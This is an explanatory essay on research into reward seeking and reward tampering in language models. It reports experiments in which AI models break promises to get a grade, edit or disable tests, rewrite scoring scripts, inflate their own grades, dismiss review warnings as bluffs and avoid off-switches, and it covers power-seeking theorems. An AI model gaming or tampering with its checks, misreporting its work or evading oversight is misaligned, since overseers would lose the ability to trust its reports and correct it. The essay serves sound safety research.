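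If an experiment states the grader's preference in the prompt, the model may not believe it or may suspect a test. In one run, GPT-5.5 assumed that a stated conflict between grader and user was a test and wrote the code that the user preferred. Højmark and colleagues therefore instilled beliefs about graders' preferences by fine-tuning models on invented memos, articles and papers. In some of these documents, OpenAI's automatic code grader gives higher scores to list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, than to loops. The documents describe preferences but never show an AI acting on them, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.

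A single belief would still leave the result ambiguous. A model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. The documents therefore also give a second authority the opposite preference. One copy of the model learns that the grader G wants feature f and the other authority D does not. A second copy learns the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy's code has the feature, the measure is

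gap = R(G wants f, D doesn't) − R(D wants f, G doesn't)

A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of 0, and one that sides with D has a negative gap. Højmark and colleagues compare log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), when they average over tasks, because a rate already near 0 or 1 has little room to move.

They used three features of coding style: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. The other authorities were the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They trained each copy on about 9,200 documents.

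To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version's gaps favoured the authority it was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to that version's training, because the original model already favoured the grader and the new preference was the weakest of the three.

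They then tested four o3 checkpoints on 14 sets of coding tasks. The average gap in the grader's favour grew against all three other authorities from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gaps between those other authorities changed comparatively little, though one would expect them to grow too if later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

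### Breaking a promise for a grade

The most striking experiment replaced style with honesty. The model has to edit a file to complete a coding task, but it can get the necessary rights only by promising a supervisor never to use the editing tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other set, the roles are reversed. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise, over about 300 runs in each condition:

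| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, also found a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late one.

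Before the fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore changed its behavior little, while learning that the grader rewards honesty changed it a lot. This suggests the checkpoint had been acting as if completion was what counted. In one run from the first condition, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. But it then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if the model gave up honestly, so it made the promise and broke it.

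Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the task, as the coding agent could have done with `test_cart.py`. This training raised gpt-oss-120b's average gap on comprehensions from 33 to 86 points. It raised Kimi K2.5's gap only from 2 to 15 points, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had absorbed the training less.

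The documents contained nothing about editing tests, and the grader's preference for comprehensions is unrelated to editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing test files would not explain why gpt-oss-120b became so much more responsive to that preference. At least in this model, training seems to have strengthened something that uses information about the grader.

### How far the results reach

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* compares an early o3 checkpoint, a late one and the released model. The checkpoints had no safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaves. The prompt asks for a number of one kind, odd or even, and contains a hint that the other kind earns the reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the other two models, under several wordings of the instructions. It sometimes did so even when the hint was in Brainfuck,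 a programming language that is hard to read, or when the prompt warned that people would review its reasoning. In some of the runs where it followed the hint despite the warning, it concluded that the warning was a bluff.

Safety training reduces this behaviour, but it's harder to say how. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, which involved falsifying a log, reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% of runs in the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to be honest for its own sake, or it may have stopped writing such reasoning down. In a test of deliberate underperformance, however, the reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

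The results are also uncertain because fine-tuning a model to implant a belief may change it in other ways. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its starting point, probably because they made honesty more prominent. This side effect can't explain the gap between the two copies, since both were trained on documents about honesty. Models also failed to recall the implanted beliefs in some tasks, so a small gap doesn't prove that a model is indifferent to its grader. The upward trend comes from a single training run of one model family, measured mostly on short tasks.

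Højmark and colleagues worry that more capable models will notice that someone has implanted a belief. In a forum discussion titled *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a reader asks whether the method works partly because no developer uses it in training yet. A developer who rewarded small gaps could teach a model to produce them without changing what it pursues.

### Reward as an end or as a means

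A model might follow the grader because it values approval for its own sake, or because doing so serves another goal, such as avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both cases, and both would produce a large gap. The difference matters because a model of the second kind has no reason to behave well once graders can no longer affect that other goal.

A commenter on the toy environment argues that the late checkpoint must be close to the first kind, because a model with a hidden long-term plan would not expose itself by following such an obvious hint. The post's author replies that training up to that point had not penalised visible misbehaviour, so such a model could have learned to go for the reward every time without reconsidering its plan. The author doubts that this checkpoint was pursuing a coherent long-term plan, because its abilities were limited, but says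 we can't infer its motives from its long, convoluted reasoning. That seems right on this evidence. The model was not being careful when it followed the obvious hint, but a model with either motive could have done the same.

Other designs can at least separate reward-seeking from deference to people who claim authority. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), some test messages come from a person who claims to grade the model's training run and to give low scores for hedging. A control version adds that the grader is off duty and that the conversation doesn't count. A model that pursues a good score for this conversation should respond less to the control, while one that defers to graders should respond to both alike. This still wouldn't show whether the model pursues the score for its own sake or as a means to something else, and since the claim is in the prompt, the model may not treat it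 as true.

### Habits, and tasks that look graded

The blogger nostalgebraist accepts the experimental results but doubts that they show how these models behave in daily use. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had the highest cheating rate that the evaluation group METR had detected in any public model with its standard setup. If it cheated that often on every task, it would be nearly useless. Yet nostalgebraist uses it for software work almost every day and reports in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* that it doesn't cheat.

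The essay separates two effects of training. One is a reflex, which stays the same whatever the context contains. For example, Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, can accurately explain why a turn of phrase annoys a particular user and then use it again. The other is flexible pursuit of reward, which adapts to evidence, as when a model tries one exploit after another until one works. Nostalgebraist thinks that nearly all the faults users meet in ordinary work are reflexes, and that flexible pursuit appears mainly in tasks that look as if they will be graded.

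Reflexes fit Turner's account well, since they are computations that training strengthened and that continue even where they no longer earn reward. The late o3 checkpoint's behaviour was not a reflex, because it changed with the model's beliefs about the grader. One model can have both reflexes and reward-seeking, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task.

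The appearance of grading may not be what matters. One of the paper's authors objects that models also exploit tests fairly often in ordinary coding. Another commenter suggests that the important difference is between short exchanges and long runs without supervision. This commenter left an agent to work until a few hundred tests passed, then found that it had disabled 15 of them and written hard-coded answers for 10 others. That task had obvious pass criteria and no supervision, so it fits either explanation. An experiment would have to vary the two separately, for instance by setting the same long task with and without visible tests.

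### Which premises survive

The measurements support Turner's first premise, that reward changes the weights and that what the resulting network pursues is a separate question. Both o3 checkpoints were trained on reward, but the early one responded only weakly to what the grader would reward. Redwood's two models both learned to hack rewards, but their gaps were 86 and 15 points. If training on reward made a model pursue reward by definition, the models would not differ in these ways.

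The second premise also holds, but it is no longer evidence against reward-seeking. If updates strengthen whatever computation led to the reward, and a language model can reason about its grader from the start, then updates can strengthen that reasoning too. The premise about timing is wrong for these models, and the premise about selection holds only to the extent that graders reward what developers intend. A model can learn to track its grader even though the convergence theorems still don't apply.

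Turner's prediction that trained agents won't chiefly value the reward signal remains open. The late o3 checkpoint followed what it took to be the grader's criteria by completing the task. It never had to choose between completing the task and getting a higher number without completing it, which Turner's proposed test requires. To meet the test's standard, a model from ordinary training would have to prefer the number more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and try to influence the reward signal itself. The checkpoint broke its promise for a grade, but it didn't meet that standard. There is therefore some support, for some models in some contexts, for safety arguments that assume only that a model does what it thinks its grader rewards. Safety arguments that assume a model is willing to change the grading process require separate evidence.

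## Reward tampering: when the grader is within reach of the text

An agent tampers with its reward if it changes the process that computes the reward or the information that process receives. An older name for this is wireheading, after a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. They became so addicted that they forgot to eat and sleep.

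A language model's ability to tamper with its grader depends on where the grader is. The scoring program may run on a computer that the model's text can't affect or be in a folder that the model can edit, or the score may be part of the text itself. The same theory covers all three cases but leads to different conclusions in each.

### Changing the reward function or its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines two kinds of tampering. Reward function tampering changes the program that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains it. Input tampering changes how the information the program receives relates to the facts that matter for the task. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to be at its destination, and stop driving.

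Both differ from gaming, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the reward function and leaves the function and its inputs alone. The coding agent could get "1 passed" in any of these ways:

| What the agent does | What the test then checks | Kind of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Edits `cart.py` to subtract the discount | The real program against the right price | Intended solution |
| Edits `cart.py` to return 90 whenever the total is 100 | The real program, but for one total only | Gaming |
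| Edits `test_cart.py` to expect 100 | The real program against the wrong price | Reward function tampering |
| Points the test at a corrected copy of `cart.py` that the shop doesn't use | The wrong program | Input tampering |

These labels depend on what the designer intended. If the shop had abolished its discount, for example, editing `test_cart.py` would be the correct repair. Everitt and colleagues assume the designer has certain conditions in mind, such as that the agent leaves the scoring program alone, and define reward function tampering as influencing the reward function by breaking those conditions. An ordinary MDP doesn't include such conditions. In it, `cart.py` and `test_cart.py` are both just parts of the state, and neither is marked as the standard for judging the other.

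### The causal diagram

Everitt and colleagues analyse tampering by adding the reward function to the MDP as a variable. Let Θₜ be the reward function in use at time t, and Θ* the one the designer intended. The agent receives R(sₜ; Θₜ), but the designer wants R(sₜ; Θ*) to be high.

They then draw a causal influence diagram, with squares for the agent's actions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into an action shows what the agent knows when it acts.

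Two paths in this diagram lead from an action to the next reward. One goes through the state of the world, when the edit repairs `cart.py` so that the program charges the right price and the test passes. The other goes through the reward function, when the edit changes the test so that it passes.

In a causal diagram, an agent can gain reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path from its actions to its reward. If no path leads from its actions to its reward function, it has no incentive to tamper with that function. But a path shows only that an effect is possible, not that the agent has an incentive to cause it. For example, an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state gains nothing by changing it.

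### Judging plans by the present reward function

A standard agent at time k chooses its actions to maximise the rewards it will actually receive:

Σₜ R(sₜ; Θₜ), for all t after k

Everitt and colleagues' remedy is an agent that predicts the same future states but scores them all with its present reward function:

Σₜ R(sₜ; Θₖ), for all t after k

The agent can't influence Θₖ, because that function was in place before the agent acted. Suppose the coding agent compares repairing the program with editing the test. Both plans score 1 if each is judged by the test that will exist after it is carried out. The present test expects 90, so under that test the repair scores 1 but the edit scores 0, because the program would still return 100.

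A complication is that the agent's later actions will follow whatever reward function it has by then. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects this. The agent can also switch either setting itself by stepping on a particular square. What an optimal agent does depends on how it plans:

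| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive | Makes both objects rewarding and collects both |
| Uses its present reward function, and takes into account that a new function would change its later actions | Avoids the user and the settings, and collects rocks |
| Uses its present reward function, and plans as if its later actions would follow it too | Doesn't avoid the user or change the settings, and ends up collecting diamonds |
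| Treats the user's correction as evidence of what the designer wants | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The agent that foresees how its behaviour will change doesn't tamper for extra reward, but it protects a mistaken goal from correction. The agent that ignores this change accepts correction. The agent that looks for evidence of the designer's wishes also accepts it, but Everitt and colleagues warn that it might seek information in undesirable ways, such as interrogating the user forcefully.

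An agent that ignores changes to its reward function can be proved to have no incentive to influence that function, but the proof requires two assumptions. The reward must depend on the state of the world and not on the reward function itself, and the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. The second assumption is doubtful for a test file. Other programmers read `test_cart.py`, and release software may block a program that fails it. If the agent's reward depended on getting the program published, the agent could have a reason to edit the test even when it judges plans by its present reward function.

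Judging plans by the present reward function also doesn't prevent input tampering, since the agent can still feed that function false inputs. To address this, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewards that depend on the whole history or on the agent's beliefs. A grader that read the coding agent's full transcript could give 0 to any run that edited the test, but it would still have to detect every kind of tampering. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), penalties stopped the kinds of reward hacking that a monitoring program detected, but the models still learned the kinds it missed. Basing rewards on beliefs requires a way to read them, and a language model has no explicit list of beliefs to inspect.

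The remedy is hard to apply directly to a language model because it is meant for an agent that predicts the results of its plans and scores them with an explicit reward function. Policy-gradient training instead uses whatever score the grader returns after the episode. The nearest equivalent is for the developer to keep a copy of the original tests and grade with that.

Suppose one of four runs repairs the program, one edits the test and two fail. If the grader runs the edited test, GRPO gives both the repair and the edit an advantage of +1. If the grader instead runs a saved copy of the original test, the repair gets +1.73 and the edit gets −0.58, the same as the failures. This works only while the agent can't reach the copy. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

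### A grader outside the text

If a model has no tools and the scoring program runs elsewhere, nothing the model writes can change the program. A response that tells the program to award full marks is only more text to score. The causal diagram therefore has no arrow from the model's actions to the reward function during the episode. Such an arrow can appear over a longer period, for example if the developer retrains the reward model on people's comparisons of the language model's latest responses, because those responses then influence the next reward model.

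The text can still mislead the grader. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict what a computer environment would return after an agent's action, and used a second model to judge the predictions. The first model learned to insert praise into its predictions, such as claims that the operation had succeeded and every field was correct. This raised its score without making the predictions more accurate. The paper's fix was to base part of the reward on a program that checks fixed facts, which praise can't influence.

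This example is closer to gaming than to input tampering, because the judge received exactly the text it was supposed to evaluate and evaluated it badly. The difference is less clear when the text describes something the grader can't see. If a grader reads only the coding agent's report in line 9, it has no other information about the files, so a false report breaks the link between the facts and the grader's input, much as the GPS bug did for the car.

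Scoring more of the text doesn't necessarily help. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that reward models that score every reasoning step can suffer from severe reward hacking, because their scores are noisier than scores for whole responses.

### A grader among the files

When a model has tools, the grader's files may be part of the world state. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested what agents do when they can edit the scoring code but nobody suggests it. The task was to improve the test score of a machine-learning program, such as an image classifier. The folder contained both the program and the script that computed its score.

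Agents based on two small open models changed the scoring script in about half of the runs. When the software used an untouched copy of the script outside the folder, the edits no longer affected the score. Scoring this way made the median run 25% to 31% longer.

Atinafu and Cohen count any change to how the script computes or reports the score, so the figure may include clumsy edits as well as attempts to raise the result. They also pool results from two agent designs, so a rate of one half could mean that one design nearly always edited the script and the other almost never did.

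*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 larger models from 2025 and earlier on longer tasks, such as searching logs and building data pipelines. It counts six kinds of exploit, including tampering, reading answers from leftover files, and pretending to have completed a required step.

The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Faked or skipped steps made up 31% of the exploits and leaked answers 24%, so most exploits weren't tampering. But tampering was among the main kinds of exploit for o1, o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, all of which had extensive reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's pretraining but was then trained mostly on example responses, used exploits in 0.6% of runs. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain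 the whole gap.

Protecting the scoring files, checking each step and limiting what the agent could read reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. On harder versions of the tasks, the exploit rate rose for every model, including from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. A low exploit rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on difficult ones.

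In 2024, when Denison and colleagues studied reward tampering in language models, researchers mainly examined it in specially designed experiments. By October 2026, as *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* notes, developers had reported reward hacking in recent frontier models in their own documentation. Reward hacking includes more than tampering, so these reports don't show how often models change their graders.

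### When the model writes part of its grader

A model can also influence its reward function by writing part of it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash write tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The model earned reward for writing valid and correct tests, even if they covered the problem poorly, and then for passing them.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. For a shopping cart program, a test might check that an empty cart has a total of 0, which a program that always returns 0 would pass. Measured reward rose, but the programs did badly on a separate set of good tests.

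Ordinary training gives the tests credit for the reward that the program earns later, so it rewards easy tests. Farquhar and colleagues instead trained each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step would be later. That judgement must not depend on how things turn out, or easy tests would be rewarded again. Trained this way, the model got a lower measured reward but wrote much better programs.

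This method may also stop a model from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. And it doesn't prevent tampering that raises the reward within a single step, such as when the model misleads the overseer or writes itself a high grade.

### A proof about self-grading

If a model's reward is the grade it gives itself, it can change the reward by writing a few tokens. Africa and Ting (2026) prove in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* that honest work is then not the optimal policy. They describe a POMDP in which the reward depends on an observation, while the designer cares about the hidden state.

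The proof assumes that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. It also assumes that a wireheading action a_w is available in every state and always produces an observed reward of 1. An action that affects the observation only by doing the task has an expected reward of at most r_task, which is less than 1.

An agent that always takes a_w earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

No policy can earn more. An agent that first does some honest work and then behaves optimally earns at most

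r_task + γ/(1 − γ)

The difference is at least

1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) − r_task = 1 − r_task

This is greater than 0, so the wireheading action is better in every state and for every discount below 1. For example, if γ = 0.9 and r_task = 0.8, wireheading earns 10, while starting with honest work earns at most 9.8.

For a language model, the action consists of an answer y and a grade g, and the reward is g. A grade of 1 is therefore optimal whether the answer is excellent or nonsense. It follows that an optimal model inflates its grades, but not that it stops doing the task.

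The assumptions fit self-grading well, because the model can always write "1" and doing so always works. They fit less well when the model tries to alter someone else's scoring program. If that attempt succeeds only half the time and otherwise earns nothing, honest work with an expected reward of 0.8 is the better choice for that step. If honest work can earn the full reward, tampering gains nothing.

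The proof also concerns the optimal policy, which training may not reach. If a model always grades itself 0.8, every reward equals the average, so the policy gradient does not change the grade. The model has to write a higher grade occasionally before training can make higher grades more common. A penalty for diverging from the reference policy changes which policy is optimal. Suppose the reference policy writes a grade of 1 with a probability of 0.1 and a grade of 0.5 otherwise. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy writes 1 only 23% of the time.

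### Grade inflation in practice

Africa and Ting tested the prediction on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks were to decide whether film reviews were positive, to do single-digit arithmetic and to summarise news articles in one sentence. They trained the models for 500 rounds under three conditions. In the Control condition, the reward was an external score and the model didn't grade itself. In the Honest condition, it graded itself but the reward was still the external score. In the Selfgrade condition, its own grade was the reward.

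Grade inflation here is the average grade minus the average external score. On summaries, it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. The models therefore overrated their summaries even when the grades didn't count, and making the grades count added about 0.37. Some of this increase may come from worse summaries, because inflation also rises when the external score falls. Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 in the Selfgrade condition, while its summaries scored about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition.

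The 0.55 figure probably overstates the models' overconfidence. The external score, ROUGE, measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score low. This matters less for the comparison between conditions because they were all scored the same way.

Grade inflation was smaller on tasks with clearly right or wrong answers. In the Selfgrade condition it was about 0.20 for film reviews, and in the Honest condition it was close to zero or negative for reviews and arithmetic. Mistral got 75% of its arithmetic right in the Selfgrade condition while inflating its grades. This is consistent with the proof, which sets no condition on the answer.

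The experiment doesn't show that the models intended to deceive anyone, since training can raise a network's grades even if the network doesn't represent what a grade is for. Africa and Ting also tested only small models with a very simple way to tamper.

A model can grade itself without writing a grade if its training method samples many of its answers to a question and rewards those that agree with the majority. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer with a probability of 0.5, the right answer with 0.4, and all other answers with a combined 0.1. With enough samples, the wrong answer wins every vote. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training then drives the probability of the most likely answer towards 1. In this example, the average reward rises from 0.5 to 1 while accuracy falls from 40% to 0.

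Experiments in *Co-rewarding* (2025) show this happening. With majority voting, the reward quickly reached its maximum, while the accuracy of the majority answers improved briefly and then collapsed to nearly zero. No single response could change the reward function much, but every update to the model changed how later votes would go. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes a remedy that uses evidence from outside the model. It gives more weight to answers that a tool has verified, so a verified answer can outvote a more common one.

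### Safety gridworlds in text

AI Safety Gridworlds is a set of small grid games from 2017 for studying unsafe behaviour in reinforcement learning. Some of the games have two scores. The observed reward is what the agent receives, and the hidden reward measures what the designer wanted. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the games into text and tested four language models that had no training on them. The table gives the average scores of two of these models:

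| Game | What the designer wants | GPT-5-mini: observed | GPT-5-mini: hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: observed | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato Watering | Water the plants, and don't just make them look watered | 13.26 | 3.41 | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Absent Supervisor | Avoid a forbidden shortcut, even when unsupervised | 28.09 | 13.39 | 25.80 | 12.30 |
| Boat Race | Complete laps of a track | 9.43 | 12.66 | 24.07 | 48.42 |
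| Safe Interruptibility | Don't avoid or disable the off-switch | −33.36 | −17.77 | −1.64 | 41.27 |

In Tomato Watering, the agent can use a bucket that makes every plant look watered. GPT-5-mini's observed reward was nearly four times its hidden reward, as one would expect if it used the bucket. But the prompt contained only the grid, the agent's symbol and the possible moves, with no mention of a reward or of plants that needed water. Since the model knew neither the goal nor the reward, it could have reached the bucket, but it couldn't have chosen the bucket over the goal to get more reward.

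A high hidden score can be equally misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 in Safe Interruptibility because it mistook the interruption square for an object to collect. It walked onto the square, and when the game shut it down, it concluded that it had picked the object up. In Absent Supervisor, all the models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present, so they weren't taking advantage of the supervisor's absence.

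### Training on the observed reward

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on four of the games, including Absent Supervisor and Boat Race but not Tomato Watering. Before training, the seven-billion-parameter model's observed and hidden scores were close, at −50 and −56 in Absent Supervisor and about −24 and −23 in Boat Race. After training, two of three runs in Absent Supervisor had observed scores of about 25 and hidden scores of about 10. In Boat Race, the scores were about 22 and 0, because the model stepped on and off one rewarded square instead of completing laps.

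Training therefore widened the gap, although it also improved the hidden score in these runs. The gaps were similar for a model with 14 billion parameters and for models trained with finer credit for each step or with prompts that encouraged exploration.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the gaps to poor exploration, since the models settled on the first rewarding strategy they found. This fits Boat Race, where Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned an observed reward of 24, slightly more than the trained model got from one square. It explains less in Absent Supervisor, because the shortcut there brings a higher observed reward when the supervisor is absent, so a model that had explored every route would still learn to take it.

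### Tampering or an unclear goal?

To test whether unclear instructions caused the low hidden scores, Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, about halfway to the 48.42 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking had reached without being told the goal. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the prompt isn't the main problem, but the remaining difference may only reflect the Thinking model's greater ability. The Instruct model was also hardly exploiting the reward before it was told the goal, since its observed score was −19.94.

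Of the games in the table, only Tomato Watering clearly involves tampering, because the bucket changes what the reward function receives. Boat Race has a flawed reward function, which an agent can exploit without tampering. Absent Supervisor tests whether an agent follows a rule when nobody enforces it. The training and the test with a stated goal both left out Tomato Watering, so they provide evidence about gaming and unclear goals but not about tampering.

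Agents that edit their scoring code are better evidence, though they may also have misunderstood the task. Atinafu and Cohen's agents were told to improve a score and were allowed to edit the files in the folder, and a small model may not have understood that the scoring script was off limits. The coding agent's instruction, "Make it pass", is ambiguous in the same way. If the agent stops editing the test once the user adds "but leave the test alone", the unclear goal probably caused the edits. If it still edits the test and then reports that it repaired the program, a misunderstanding is a much less likely explanation.

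During training, the cause of an edit makes no immediate difference, because rewarding the edit makes it more probable either way. What the model learns may also affect its behaviour elsewhere. Thaman cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which learning to hack rewards in coding tasks could lead to deception and sabotage-like behaviour in some other tests. Some changes to the training reduced these effects.

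## Optimal-policy arguments: does a text-writing agent seek power?

An agent that edits its test file gains reward on one task. Some safety researchers have a larger worry: agents with very different goals would all resist shutdown and acquire resources, because these steps help with almost any goal. For example, a robot cannot fetch coffee or prove theorems once someone has switched it off. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 put forward this thesis, known as instrumental convergence.

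*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned the power-seeking thesis into theorems about Markov decision processes (MDPs). Alex Turner, the lead author, later argued that trained agents don't generally optimise reward. The theorems compare actions by how many reward functions make each one optimal. For a language model, the result depends on whether those reward functions are defined over states of the world or over text.

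### Power as average success

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent would do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

Here V*_R(s) is the value of s under the best policy for the reward function R, and the expectation averages over a distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front converts the discounted sum into an average reward per step.

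Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that must stay in one state forever, such as "switched off", has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With nine states to choose from, its power is 9/10. An action seeks power in this sense if it leads to states where the agent has more power, and this need not involve power over anyone else.

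### What "most reward functions" means

This average depends on the distribution of goals. If we know that the agent wants to be off, "switched off" has the highest power. The theorems therefore compare each reward function with its permutations, which rearrange the same reward values among the states.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die at once, or go right and end up with a cherry or an apple. Of the six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, two make death best and four make a fruit best. "Most reward functions favour going right" means that in every family of reward functions formed by permuting values in this way, at least as many strictly favour going right as going left.

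The theorems require a symmetry in the environment. The futures available after one action must contain a copy of those available after the other, meaning that swapping the names of some states turns every future in the smaller set into one in the larger. The same swap turns any reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger, so the reward functions favouring the smaller set can never outnumber those favouring the larger.

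Exact copies are rare, but a looser version covers agents that maximise their long-run average reward. For these agents, only the states they end up in matter. If shutdown is a single state the agent can't leave, and the agent could instead settle in at least two other states, more permutations favour avoiding shutdown than accepting it.

Turner and colleagues proved this for optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Their result concerns where the agent ends up, and they give an example in which gaining power on the way would be a detour for most reward functions. They also acknowledge that designers try to choose a good reward function, so some permutations are more likely than others in practice.

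### What the goal is about

Turner later found that the theorems don't require an MDP. They apply whenever an agent chooses among finite sets of probability distributions over outcomes and maximises expected utility. The agent doesn't need to see the full state, so the theorems can still apply to the coding agent even though it can't see some files. But to apply them, we still have to decide what counts as an outcome.

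Turner's example was an agent that flips pixels in a camera image. In a smaller version, an agent controls a screen. Its first action either breaks the screen, which then stays dark, or leaves it working. On each of the next three steps it presses one of four buttons, and a working screen shows a different picture for each button. If utilities are independent draws from one distribution, the chance that breaking the screen is best depends on what has the utility:

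| What has utility | Possibilities with a broken screen | Possibilities with a working screen | Chance that breaking it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sequence of pictures (an observation history) | 1 | 64 | 1/65 |
| Each picture separately, added up over the steps (a reward for states) | 1 | 4 | 1/5 |
| The sequence of buttons and pictures (an action-observation history) | 64 | 64 | 1/2 |

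With ten steps instead of three, the first chance falls to about one in a million and the others stay the same. Instrumental convergence is therefore strong for observation histories, moderate for states and absent for action-observation histories. With action-observation histories, the agent can still press the buttons of a broken screen in 64 sequences over three steps, and a utility function may prefer any of them. Turner compares optimal behaviour for most such utility functions to random twitching.

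A language model's context is an action-observation history, since it contains both the model's own tokens and everything from outside. If utility can depend on the text in any way, the last row applies, with one exception.

### Counting finished texts

The exception is the end-of-sequence token, because it makes the tree of texts uneven. Suppose the vocabulary has two words, *a* and *b*, and an end token, and the software stops every text after two words. There are seven finished texts: the empty one, *a*, *b*, *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb*. If each has an independent random reward, stopping at once has a 1/7 chance of being best, while starting with *a* and starting with *b* each have a 3/7 chance. With at most ten words, there are 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 finished texts, so the chance for stopping at once falls to 1/2,047.

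Without an end token, all finished texts have the same length. Whatever that length is, half of the texts start with each of the two words, so neither first word is favoured.

Continuing only keeps more texts available. It doesn't give the model money, computers or influence over anyone, or let it write past the software's maximum length. A working plan for a cyberattack and a list of random words each count as one text, so the count doesn't favour the first word of the plan over the first word of the list. One could still call this preference for continuing a form of shutdown avoidance, since the end token leads to a state the process never leaves.

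Independent random rewards are also a poor description of training. A grader that gives short answers higher scores can make it optimal to end early. The penalty for leaving the reference policy also limits how far the optimal policy can move from it. Suppose the reference policy ends a text at once half the time, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the penalty coefficient β is 0.5. The penalised optimum can then change the odds of stopping at once by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, so it stops at once between 12% and 88% of the time, even if there are billions of longer texts.

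### The chatbot and the action log

In 2021 Turner discussed text-writing agents online with a commenter called Ofer, who gave the example of a chatbot whose messages appear in an Earth-like world and whose reward is what a customer pays. No computer in that world runs the chatbot, so nobody there can switch it off. Ofer suggested that the best message might manipulate the customer into starting a process that takes over most of the world's computers, so that nobody could interfere with the payments.

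Turner replied that if the strings written so far determine the state, this environment is a regular tree. Events in the world don't change which strings the agent can write next. Every state therefore has the same power, and most reward functions favour no particular string. Ofer had described a single reward function with a dangerous optimum, but instrumental convergence is a claim about most reward functions.

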